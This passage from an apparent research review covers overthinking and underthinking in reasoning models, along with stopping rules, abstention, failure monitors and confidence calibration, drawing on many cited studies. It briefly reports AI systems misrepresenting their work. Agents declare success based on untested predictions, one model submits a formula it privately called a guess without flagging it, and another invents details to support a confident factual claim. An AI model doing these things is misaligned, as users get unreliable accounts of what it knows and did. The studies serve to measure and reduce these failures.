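Zhou and colleagues also calculated that a perfect stopping rule, with access to the right answers, would raise accuracy by 1.8 points on the small model and 2.5 points on a larger one, and save 39% of the tokens. The loss Guan and colleagues measured on MATH500 was also 1.8 points. For mathematics of this kind, the main objection to long traces is therefore the time and money they take. Zhou and colleagues tested only mathematics, and no model above 8 billion parameters, so the larger losses on GPQA and LiveCodeBench remain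 in doubt.

Their work also explains why charts of accuracy against length so often slope downwards. If three of four unfinished traces currently have the right answer, and two of those three finish, accuracy among the traces still running drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. On the small DeepSeek model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Answers in the traces that kept going improved accuracy by 8.5 points over that range, but successful traces finishing lowered it by 16.8. The same effect probably exaggerates the decline in a chart by Caldarella and colleagues, in which the chance of still being right falls to about 20% some 100 steps after the first right answer, because only unusually long traces run for another 100 steps.

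### Questions that get harder with thought

On some tasks, longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and researchers have built tests that expose this. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set-up, they asked the model for more or less thinking. In the other, they let the model decide how long to think, collected five responses to each question and sorted them by length. The first set-up gives better evidence that length itself affects accuracy, because in the second a long trace may be a symptom of a model that is already struggling with the question.

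In their simplest test, they told models about an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% with long reasoning, in both set-ups. With computer code as the irrelevant material, its accuracy fell to around 80% when it was asked to think more. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, but only in the comparison of responses sorted by length. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier. In the traces, models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and sometimes considered the simple answer before going back to the distractions.

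Familiar wording can mislead a model in a similar way. One question describes the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognized the birthday paradox and began calculating probabilities. When Gema and colleagues requested a given amount of thinking, o3 did better if extra distractions made the puzzle harder to recognize.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but as Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Including 8 or 16 students with known grades in the prompt largely fixed this without changing the stopping point.

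On logic puzzles with many linked clues, longer responses were less accurate when the models chose their own length. When Gema and colleagues requested more thinking, results were mixed, with some models improving. This suggests that much of the apparent harm from longer thinking came from reasoning that had already gone wrong, since the longest traces were full of second-guessing and attempts to try every arrangement.

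These failures don't occur on every task, since the models kept their high accuracy with long reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant details. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist the same tricks. Still, irrelevant material is common in practice, for example when a search tool adds loosely related documents to a prompt. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of responses by length with misleading passages added. Longer responses were then less accurate for every model and benchmark tested, including two benchmarks on which they had been more accurate without the passages. Because this comparison also sorted responses by length, it can't show how much of the lost accuracy was caused by the extra reasoning.

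### Agents that plan instead of looking

An agent can check its ideas by acting, such as by running a program to see whether it works. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "overthinking" to mean an agent's tendency to rely on its own reasoning when it should be getting feedback. This is different from continuing to reason after the answer has stopped improving, and it can even make an agent stop too soon.

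Cuadron and colleagues looked for three patterns in agents' attempts to fix real software bugs. In "analysis paralysis", the agent keeps planning and makes little progress. In "rogue actions", it issues several commands without waiting to see whether the first one worked. In "premature disengagement", it gives up or declares success based on its own predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each attempt, without being told whether the fix had succeeded, and scored it from 0 to 10 for these patterns. The researchers compared its scores with those of four experts on 20 records and found close agreement.

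Across about 3,900 attempts by 19 models, higher overthinking scores were associated with fewer fixed bugs. Among reasoning models, success rates were about eight percentage points lower for each extra point in a model's average score. This doesn't prove that overthinking caused the failures. An agent may plan more because it is stuck on a problem it can't solve, and the judge could see it struggling, which may have affected the score.

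Whatever the cause, the score was useful for choosing between attempts. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of the bugs at high effort for $1,400 and 21.0% at low effort for $400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3% for $800. Choosing among three low-effort attempts the same way fixed 30.3% for $1,200.

Low effort didn't reduce this kind of overthinking. The average score was 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort, so the agent that thought less relied more on untested predictions. Giving o1 a built-in way to call tools made a much larger difference, raising its success rate at high effort to 47.7% and lowering its score to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues caution that tool calling alone probably can't explain the whole improvement, because it helped much less on a separate test. Users of this kind of agent need it to check the evidence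 earlier more than they need a shorter trace.

### The defense of checking

Most tests for overthinking judge a model's decision to check its answer after the result of the check is known. Checking looks redundant if the answer was already right, and harmful if it led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. But the model has to decide whether to check before it knows the result. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) marks the first sentence where a right answer appears, but is suitably careful not to assume that everything after it is redundant.

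In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps in mathematics traces and found that 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed an earlier result. They treat this as a sign of overuse, but the other 5% to 15% corrected something. Suppose a check takes 200 tokens. On the $2 question, it costs a waiting user about 4 cents, so it needs to raise the chance of a right answer by at least 2 percentage points. If one check in ten finds an error, at least a fifth of those corrections must turn a wrong final answer into a right one. For an overnight job, one correction in a hundred would be enough. Even a check that changes nothing can help a model decide when to say that it doesn't know.

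This justifies checking in general, but not the way current models do it. Models should check most where mistakes are likely, but Long and colleagues found that all four of their models spent a larger share of their steps on reflection in MATH500 than in the harder AIME problems. They then built a system that compares each new check with records of similar past checks and prompts the model to move on if those were mostly useless. It reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, so some wasteful checks can be identified before their results are known. Even the largest saving is much smaller than the 64.3% of thinking that comes after the measured peak.

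*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) scores models on thinking too little as well as too much, because a model that never checks its work would score highest on a test that penalized only long traces.

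## Testing for thinking that ends too soon or never ends

A model can also fail its user by stopping too early, dropping an approach that would have worked, or continuing to work on a question it will never answer. Researchers have described four such failures.

| Failure | Sign in the trace | What would serve the user better |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a good idea | The answer is wrong, but the trace contains an unfinished route to the right one | Finishing that route |
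| Giving up | Traces get shorter as problems get harder, with plenty of tokens left | More thought if it would help, otherwise an admission of failure |
| Not converging | The trace loops or reaches its cap without an end-of-thinking marker | Stopping early and saying that the problem is unsolved |
| Missing that a question has no answer | The model notes that something is missing, then carries on | Asking for the missing information, or declining to answer |

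Of the four, only giving up shortens traces. The other three often lengthen them, so a model can write thousands of tokens and still think too little about the approach that mattered.

### Good ideas left unfinished

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for a model's habit of leaving promising approaches too soon. In the paper's main example, QwQ-32B-Preview tried 25 approaches to a competition problem in 7,681 tokens and ended with a guess. Its first approach took 411 tokens and would have led to the right answer if the model had finished it.

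Their underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after the first good idea:

underthinking score = (1/N) · Σ (1 − tokens up to the end of the first good idea in response i / all tokens in response i)

N is the number of wrong responses, and a response with no good idea scores 0. The QwQ example scores 1 − 411/7,681, or 94.6%. DeepSeek-R1's scores averaged 65.4% on the hardest MATH500 problems, 58.8% on GPQA and 37.0% on AIME 2024.

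To calculate the score, one model split each trace wherever the approach changed. Two other models judged whether each piece could lead to the right answer, and the researchers counted a piece as good if either judge was fully confident that it could. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one good piece.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. When the researchers tested the judges on 90 examples, the judges approved 18.2% of the bad ideas. If such errors are independent, the judges have a 70% chance of approving at least one idea in a trace with six ideas, all bad. The judges also saw the correct answer, which makes it easier to see promise in a half-finished idea.

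Changing how often the model switches gives better evidence. Wang, Liu and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" by 3 during the first 600 tokens of each new approach. At a temperature of 1, this makes such a word about 20 times less likely relative to the other options. QwQ's accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% on AIME 2024, but by only 1.5 points on GPQA and 0.6 on the hardest MATH500 problems. With DeepSeek-R1, the penalty cut switching words per response from 13.8 to 5.7, while accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 73.8% to 74.8%. If switching were the main reason for R1's mistakes, removing more than half of it should have helped more. R1 probably switched mostly because its current approach wasn't working.

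*SteadyThought* (2026) therefore discourages only unnecessary switches. At a point where the model changed its approach, it makes the model follow the earlier approach to a final answer instead. Training then favors sticking with the earlier approach where it was promising. Completing the abandoned approach is also a more direct test than asking a judge, because it shows where that approach leads.

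Newer models still switch between ideas more often as problems get harder. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 113 mathematics problems, most of them unsolved. Kimi K2.6 switched 1.45 times per 1,000 tokens on problems with known solutions and 3.41 times on problems whose solution would be a major breakthrough. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 1.16 to 1.81. These counts come from keywords, so they don't show how many of the dropped ideas were any good.

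### Giving up on hard problems

The best-known evidence of giving up comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers who used puzzles they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

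As the puzzles grew, the models thought for longer and their accuracy fell. Near the point where accuracy reached zero, their thinking became shorter again, even though most traces were well below the length limit. This drop in thinking length was steepest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the design of the tests. Writing out the solution to Tower of Hanoi with 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, at about 10 tokens per move, which is more than the models' limit of 64,000. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the models were scored zero for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials.

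Shojaee and colleagues then removed the towers with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, and the main result held. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need only 127 or 255 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. In River Crossing, performance mostly collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that the failures began well before the token limit, but argues that the models chose to stop. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

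In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Gemini still failed from around eight disks, and its thinking per request still fell. But in River Crossing, it solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, and it used the most tokens on those puzzles.

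So the length limit doesn't fully explain the shorter thinking on the Tower of Hanoi, but models don't always think less when a puzzle defeats them. Whether stopping early harms users depends on what more thinking would have achieved. If the chance of a right answer stays near zero however long the model thinks, it's best to stop immediately. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of Gemini work on the tower together. The pair kept using many tokens, but often moved disks back and forth endlessly and did worse than a single copy. In that case, at least, persistence didn't help, and it would have been better to stop and offer the short program that Lawsen asked for.

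More recent models show the same decline, but it is milder. The table gives the average number of tokens that Wang, Motwani and colleagues recorded on failed attempts. The researchers themselves judged how difficult the unsolved problems were.

| Model | Solution known | Probably within reach | Needs new insight | Would be a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 101,700 | 81,900 | 81,600 | 73,900 |
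| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79,100 | 63,500 | 61,800 | 54,800 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65,600 | 67,900 | 59,500 | 59,400 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60,900 | 53,700 | 60,600 | 64,100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31,300 | 24,300 | 22,100 | 19,900 |

The "solution known" column is based on only seven to nine failures per model. Four of the models used 10% to 18% fewer tokens on the hardest unsolved problems than on the easiest ones, while Kimi K2.6 used 19% more.

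Comparing failures with successes hides this pattern, because models usually spend longer on problems they fail. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82,400 tokens on failed attempts and 43,800 on successful ones. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports a larger gap for the same model, with the typical failed attempt four to six times as long as the typical successful one.

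How the model ends a hopeless attempt matters more to the user than the drop in tokens. In one trace, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and then submitted a formula that it had called a guess in the trace. The task required an answer in a fixed format, which left the model little room to say it had failed. But a user who saw only the formula would not have known it was a guess.

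Agents can give up after a single failed search. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) examines two small downloadable models that use tools to find things in images. Giving up or answering prematurely accounted for 75.1% of failures by Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and 85.4% of those by Gemma4-E4B. GPT-6.1 classified the failures, and a human agreed with it on 96% of a sample of 50. The problem remained after a round of ordinary training, so the researchers changed the training. After a wrong answer, software now deletes the last attempt, adds a phrase encouraging the model to explore and forces another tool call. Persistence is more likely to help here than in the Tower of Hanoi, because each new look at the image can supply information that the model didn't have.

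### Traces that never finish

Some traces never reach an end-of-thinking marker. *Token Budget Saturation* (Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar, 2026) studied them in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The study first looked for the minimum sufficient budget, which is the smallest thinking budget that gives at least 95% of the model's accuracy without a budget, provided every larger budget does too. It tested budgets from 256 to 4,096 tokens and capped every response at 10,000 tokens, including those with no thinking budget.

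| Benchmark | Accuracy without a budget | Minimum sufficient budget | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (elementary-school word problems) | 74.0% | 256 tokens | 256 to 512 |
| MATH-500 | 62.5% | 256 tokens | 256 to 4,096 |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 59.5% | None found | – |

This doesn't establish that 256 tokens of reasoning are enough for ordinary mathematics. The interval for MATH-500 covers every budget tested. A model forced to close its trace early can also continue reasoning in its answer, as Koh and colleagues found, and those tokens don't count toward the budget. Finally, the model scored almost as well on AIME as on the much easier MATH-500, so the software that extracted its answers may have missed some correct ones on MATH-500. That would make the comparison between budgets less reliable.

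Of the 200 AIME traces, 113 ended by themselves, and 96.5% of those gave the right answer. The other 87 were still running at 10,000 tokens, and only 11.5% of them were right. Among the hardest third of the problems, all 18 finished traces were right and all 41 unfinished ones were wrong. The 87 unfinished traces used about 65% of all the tokens.

However, a trace still running at 10,000 tokens may finish later. The six models that Guan and colleagues tested averaged 13,121 thinking tokens on recent AIME problems. Oladri and colleagues also had the model always pick its top-scoring token, which removes the random variation that could break a loop.

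Literal loops seem to be mainly a problem of small models trained to imitate larger ones. According to Oladri and colleagues, *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that such models loop substantially more than the models they imitate. Wang, Motwani and colleagues found detectable loops in at most 1% of responses from three large downloadable models. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) classifies futile reasoning by its content. Plausible derivations with hidden errors made up 57% to 68% of cases, and endless new attempts made up 30% to 40%. Plain repetition fell from 13% to 2% as problems got harder. Software that looks only for repeated text would therefore miss most futile reasoning.

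Recognizing a hopeless trace early would save the most computation. Oladri and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activations during the first 300 tokens. Given one trace that finishes and one that doesn't, their best probe could tell which was which about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 61% may be too high, because they counted any result below 50% as equally far above it (45% became 55%), so pure chance would also have scored over 50%. A stopping rule based on this probe would cut off many traces that would have succeeded.

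*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports much better predictions, based on the model's internal state at the end of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. In four downloadable models, a simple classifier separated the questions the model would solve from those it wouldn't with 97% to 99% accuracy. But the questions came from four competitions, some much easier than others, so the classifier may mostly have detected which questions were hard, a possibility Zhang and colleagues mention. Their accuracy figures are also consistent with a pool of only 130 questions. Oladri and colleagues used problems from a single competition and tried to predict whether the trace would finish, which may be harder.

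In all four models, the final answer was wrong every time a trace contained more phrases expressing doubt, such as "I'm not 100% sure", than confident ones, such as "So, no mistake".

Zhang and colleagues built one monitor that tracks such phrases and another that reads the model's internal state before reasoning begins. If a monitor predicts failure, the software makes the model respond that it can't solve the question and outline a possible approach. With outputs limited to 4,096 tokens, the monitor that saved more tokens for each model cut token use on unsolved questions by 62.7% to 93.6%. Simply instructing the models to abstain had almost no effect.

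Whether a monitor is worth using depends on whether a user is waiting for the answer. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the monitor that reads the internal state lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 73.8% and saved about 660 tokens per question, averaged over solved and unsolved questions. At the prices in the $2 example, it saves 13 cents per question when a user is waiting and less than one cent in an overnight job, while the lost accuracy costs 6 cents in both cases. The monitor would be worth more if wrong answers did damage, because it replaces many of them with an admission of failure.

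### Questions without an answer

Suppose a user asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at noon and travels at 60 miles an hour. The model can't work out the answer without the distance, however long it thinks. It should stop as soon as it notices that the distance is missing and ask how far the train is going.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens on questions with a missing premise as on well-defined questions. They often noticed the gap early, but then reread the question, guessed at what the user meant and doubted their own conclusion. Models without reasoning training gave shorter responses and identified the problem quickly. An early remark that something is missing, followed by a long trace, is therefore a good sign of this failure.

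The problem extends beyond missing premises. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include false assumptions, outdated information, vague requests and questions whose answers nobody knows. Models trained to reason rightly declined to answer 24% less often on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

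*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but don't say in their answers when a problem is unsolvable. The main difficulty therefore seems to be acting on this distinction. A reward like the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero could contribute, since "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, while a guess may be right.

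Refusing more often isn't always better. If a wrong answer does no damage, a model with a 60% chance of getting the $2 question right gives up $1.20 of expected value by declining to answer. A fair test therefore also has to count refusals of answerable questions. All three studies date from 2025, and newer models may handle such questions better.

### Scoring both mistakes together

The easy half of *OptimalThinkingBench* contains 1,327 general questions, such as how long a one-meter rod is in centimeters, and 133 simple mathematics problems. A language model wrote the general questions, and the researchers kept only those that it answered correctly in all eight attempts. The hard half has 550 puzzles of 11 types and 60 competition problems. The researchers chose puzzle types and competitions on which a small Qwen3 model with thinking beat a far larger one without thinking by more than 10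 percentage points.

On the easy half, a right answer earns

credit = 1 − (thinking tokens / 1,000)

with a minimum of zero. A right answer after 200 tokens earns 0.8, and one after 1,000 or more earns nothing, like a wrong answer. The hard half measures accuracy with no penalty for length. If E is the average credit on the easy half and H is the accuracy on the hard half, then

combined score = 2 · E · H / (E + H)

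This average stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a model can't do well by excelling at only one half.

| Model | Easy half | Hard half | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 78.6 | **65.0** | **71.1** |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | **97.4** | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | 96.7 | 18.9 | 31.7 |
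| Qwen3-235B, thinking on | 14.6 | 55.5 | 23.2 |

None of the 33 models did well on both halves. With thinking on, Qwen3-235B answered 98.3% of the easy questions correctly but lost most of the credit because it used an average of 1,632 thinking tokens. Turning thinking off removed this penalty but cut the model's accuracy on the hard half by about two thirds.

Methods that shorten traces also often raise scores on easy questions and lower them on hard ones, because they shorten even the traces that need to be long. One such method, SB-DS, cut a small DeepSeek model's thinking on easy questions by 91%. The model's score on easy questions rose from 25.4 to 73.9, but its score on hard questions fell from 23.6 to 14.5, and the combined score hardly changed. AdaptThink was more selective, cutting tokens by 82% on easy questions and 13% on hard ones, and it improved both scores.

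To be selective, a model must tell easy questions from hard ones, but the models often responded to superficial features instead. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the thinking by about 42 tokens. The models also produced longer traces for questions with numerical answers, even simple factual ones.

The combined score can rise even when a user is worse off. L1, a method that includes length in the training reward, raised Qwen3-8B's combined score from 24.3 to 28.5. On the hard half, it saved about 9,000 tokens per question but lowered accuracy by 13.1 points. In the $2 example, that loss of accuracy costs the user 26 cents per question. A user waiting for the answer gains about $1.76 from the saved tokens and is clearly better off, but a user running an overnight job gains only 9 cents and is worse off.

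The two halves also measure something slightly different from over- and underthinking. On the hard half, a model loses points for every wrong answer, even after a long and thorough attempt. On the easy half, only tokens inside the trace count, so a model can improve its score by moving its reasoning into the answer.

The models in these results date from 2025, and some newer ones need very little thinking. *TuringSpace* (2026) tests ten models on interactive versions of the puzzles websites use to block bots. At medium effort, models that thought longer tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.75 between success and the logarithm of thinking tokens. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and succeeded 32.0% of the time. Raising the effort setting on four models improved only some of them. A short trace is therefore poor evidence of underthinking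 unless a longer one from the same model does better.

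## Testing whether confidence is right when the model stops

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Users deciding whether to act on an answer rely on the model being well calibrated when it stops thinking, and so do stopping rules that end the thinking once the model is confident enough. A model can be well calibrated at every fixed point in its traces and still be overconfident when it stops.

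### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gets 12 right. It gives ten answers with 90% confidence, of which eight are right, and ten with 50% confidence, of which four are right. The most common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group g) · |accuracy in g − average confidence in g|

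Both groups are off by 10 points, so the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (p_i − c_i)²

N is the number of answers, p_i is the confidence in answer i, and c_i is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This model scores 0.21. Lower is better on both measures. A third measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

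| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on ten answers, 50% on the other ten | 0.10 | **0.21** | **0.71** |
| 60% on all twenty answers | **0** | 0.24 | 0.50 |

A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns about this weakness and reports all three measures.

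### Three kinds of confidence

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "90%" or "almost certain". Users of commercial models often have no other measure of confidence, because the companies generally don't expose the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

Answer-token confidence comes from those probabilities. Software interrupts the trace, has the model write a trial answer, and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of its n tokens:

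confidence = (P₁ · P₂ · … · P_n)^(1/n)

*Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. An answer with two tokens at 0.9 and 0.6 therefore scores √0.54, or about 0.73. The paper cautions that a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance of being right. The score reflects how predictable the answer is given the trace, and a long argument for a wrong answer can make that answer very predictable.

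The third kind of confidence comes from a probe of the model's internal activations, and its meaning depends on what researchers trained the probe to predict. In *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026), the probe's score rises towards 1 as the agent settles on an action, which may be the wrong one. The scale also varies between models. *TERMINATOR* (2026) reports that one type of probe gave systematically lower scores on Qwen3 models than on Ministral models, so each family needed its own stopping threshold.

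The model's confidence in the next word of its trace is a different measure from these. *THINKROUTER* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the probability of the most likely next token throughout the thinking of two models. Traces that ended in wrong answers mostly had fewer low-confidence steps than traces that ended in right ones, and confidence was low or falling sharply just before the end-of-thinking marker. The models were using an experimental method that carries forward a blend of likely tokens instead of picking one, so ordinary traces may behave differently. Still, a fluent trace with no hesitation isn't evidence that the answer is right.

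### Does longer thinking cause overconfidence?

The most favorable evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models, built on four 32-billion-parameter models, with their non-reasoning counterparts. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets covering trivia, mathematics and other academic subjects, and chose one of ten confidence levels for each answer. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The published results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3, are identical to three decimal places on all six sets, which suggests a copying error. If one of the two is excluded, the finding still holds in 27 of the remaining 30 comparisons.

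Greater accuracy doesn't explain the improvement. On one trivia set, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its counterpart 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE, 0.209 against 0.246. Yoon and colleagues also cut traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. On trivia questions, calibration improved steadily along the trace while accuracy changed little.

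Doubts and second thoughts in the trace seem to produce much of this benefit. One reasoning model had an ECE of 0.150 on trivia without thinking and 0.042 after full thinking. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 remove the alternatives and backtracking from its traces, keeping only the steps that supported the final answer, the ECE rose to 0.161 while accuracy hardly changed. Methods that shorten traces by cutting second thoughts could therefore make a model overconfident without an accuracy test revealing it. But forcing the models to continue past their own stopping point by adding the word "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration.

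Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion, but they measured something different. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from the UN climate panel's reports and asked it to guess how confident the panel's scientists were in each one, from "low" to "very high". As the thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the guesses went from 6% too high on average to 21.3% too high. In a similar test on cancer hazards, the figure rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

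This test did not measure the model's confidence in its own answers. A model could overrate the scientists' confidence while having little confidence in its own guess. Accuracy on the climate statements also fell early, from a peak of 45.0% with budgets of 64 to 192 tokens to 35.7% at 768, and was back at its no-thinking level of 41.7% with the maximum budget of 24,576. These results are weak evidence that a trace of several thousand tokens makes a model more confident in its answers than a trace of several hundred.

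Hiremath and Hiremath also argue that longer reasoning can cause overconfidence, but their figures mostly suggest the opposite. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, to write different amounts of reasoning on 47 trick questions.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
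| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

Confidence was close to its ceiling from the start and could hardly rise, while accuracy rose, so overconfidence halved. Overconfidence grew only between light and medium reasoning, where accuracy fell. Hiremath and Hiremath base their argument on ECE, which they put at 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with light reasoning and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. These values can't be right if they describe the same answers, because ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was at least 0.245. Only 42% of all responses in the study contained a usable answer and confidence level, which is another reason not to rely on the study as evidence for or against their argument.

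Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, help explain the conflict. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini with low, medium and high reasoning. On the science questions in GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by more.

They also found that ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude on questions the models got wrong at every level. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, and o3-mini had become 7 points more confident in its wrong answers. But any general rise in confidence would look bad in this comparison, because it leaves out questions the model always gets right, where the same rise would improve calibration.

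In one example from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), gpt-oss-20b declined to answer a factual question about a person at low effort because it was unsure. With more reasoning, it suggested that a professional association had recognized the person "maybe in 2005", invented details to support the date, and gradually became confident. By contrast, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made models less overconfident on tasks with several correct solutions.

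Much of the disagreement depends on whether thinking can turn up new evidence. On a calculation, a second method may expose a mistake. On a trivia question that the model half remembers, a rival answer may come to mind. If the model has no relevant knowledge, longer thinking can only add text supporting a guess. The studies also used different baselines. Yoon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, and one of their non-reasoning models had rated its confidence in more than 80% of its trivia answers at about 85% or 95%, so there was plenty of overconfidence to correct. Mei and colleagues compared longer thinking with shorter thinking, which had probably already corrected some of the overconfidence.

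Newer models are still overconfident. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each statistic, the model gave a range that should have had a 95% chance of containing the true value. Depending on the model and effort setting, the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. Higher effort made the ranges wider but didn't significantly change how often they contained the true value.

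### How stopping selects lucky readings

Imagine an ideal reasoner whose confidence p_t at any point t is the true probability that its current answer is right, given everything it has seen:

P(current answer is right | everything seen up to t) = p_t

Suppose this reasoner stops as soon as p_t reaches 90%. Its decision to stop depends only on what it has seen, and p_t already accounts for all of that. Its stopping therefore adds no information, and 90% of the answers it gives at that level will be right. No stopping rule that depends only on what the reasoner has seen can make it overconfident.

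Real confidence readings are noisy. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and software checks its confidence up to ten times during each trace, stopping at the first reading of 90%. Each check has a 10% chance of giving a reading of 90%, and otherwise gives 67.8%, whether or not the answer is right. The average reading is 70%, the same as the accuracy, and the ECE at any one check is only 0.04. But the chance of getting at least one reading of 90% in ten checks is

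1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

So about 65% of the traces stop with a reading of 90%, but only 70% of those traces' answers are right. The ECE measured where each trace stops is about 0.14, more than three times as high. The rule has selected readings that are high by chance, much as truncation probing selects points where accuracy is high by chance.

Perfect calibration at every check doesn't prevent this. Suppose the two readings are the same as before, but the higher one appears at 12.9% of checks for right answers and 3.3% for wrong ones. At any given check, both readings, 90% and 67.8%, then match the share of answers that are right, so the ECE is zero. If the checks are otherwise independent, 61% of traces stop at a reading of 90%, but only about 86% of those answers are right. The shortfall arises because the rule doesn't take into account the earlier low readings, each of which was evidence against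 the answer. The later the first high reading comes, the more of this evidence the rule leaves out.

| First reading of 90% | Answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Check 1 | 90% |
| Check 5 | 86% |
| Check 10 | 78% |

The earlier user gains $2 from a right answer and loses $8 from a wrong one. That user gains an average of $1.00 per answer when the model stops at the first check but loses about 20 cents per answer when it stops at the tenth, even though the model's confidence is the same in both cases.

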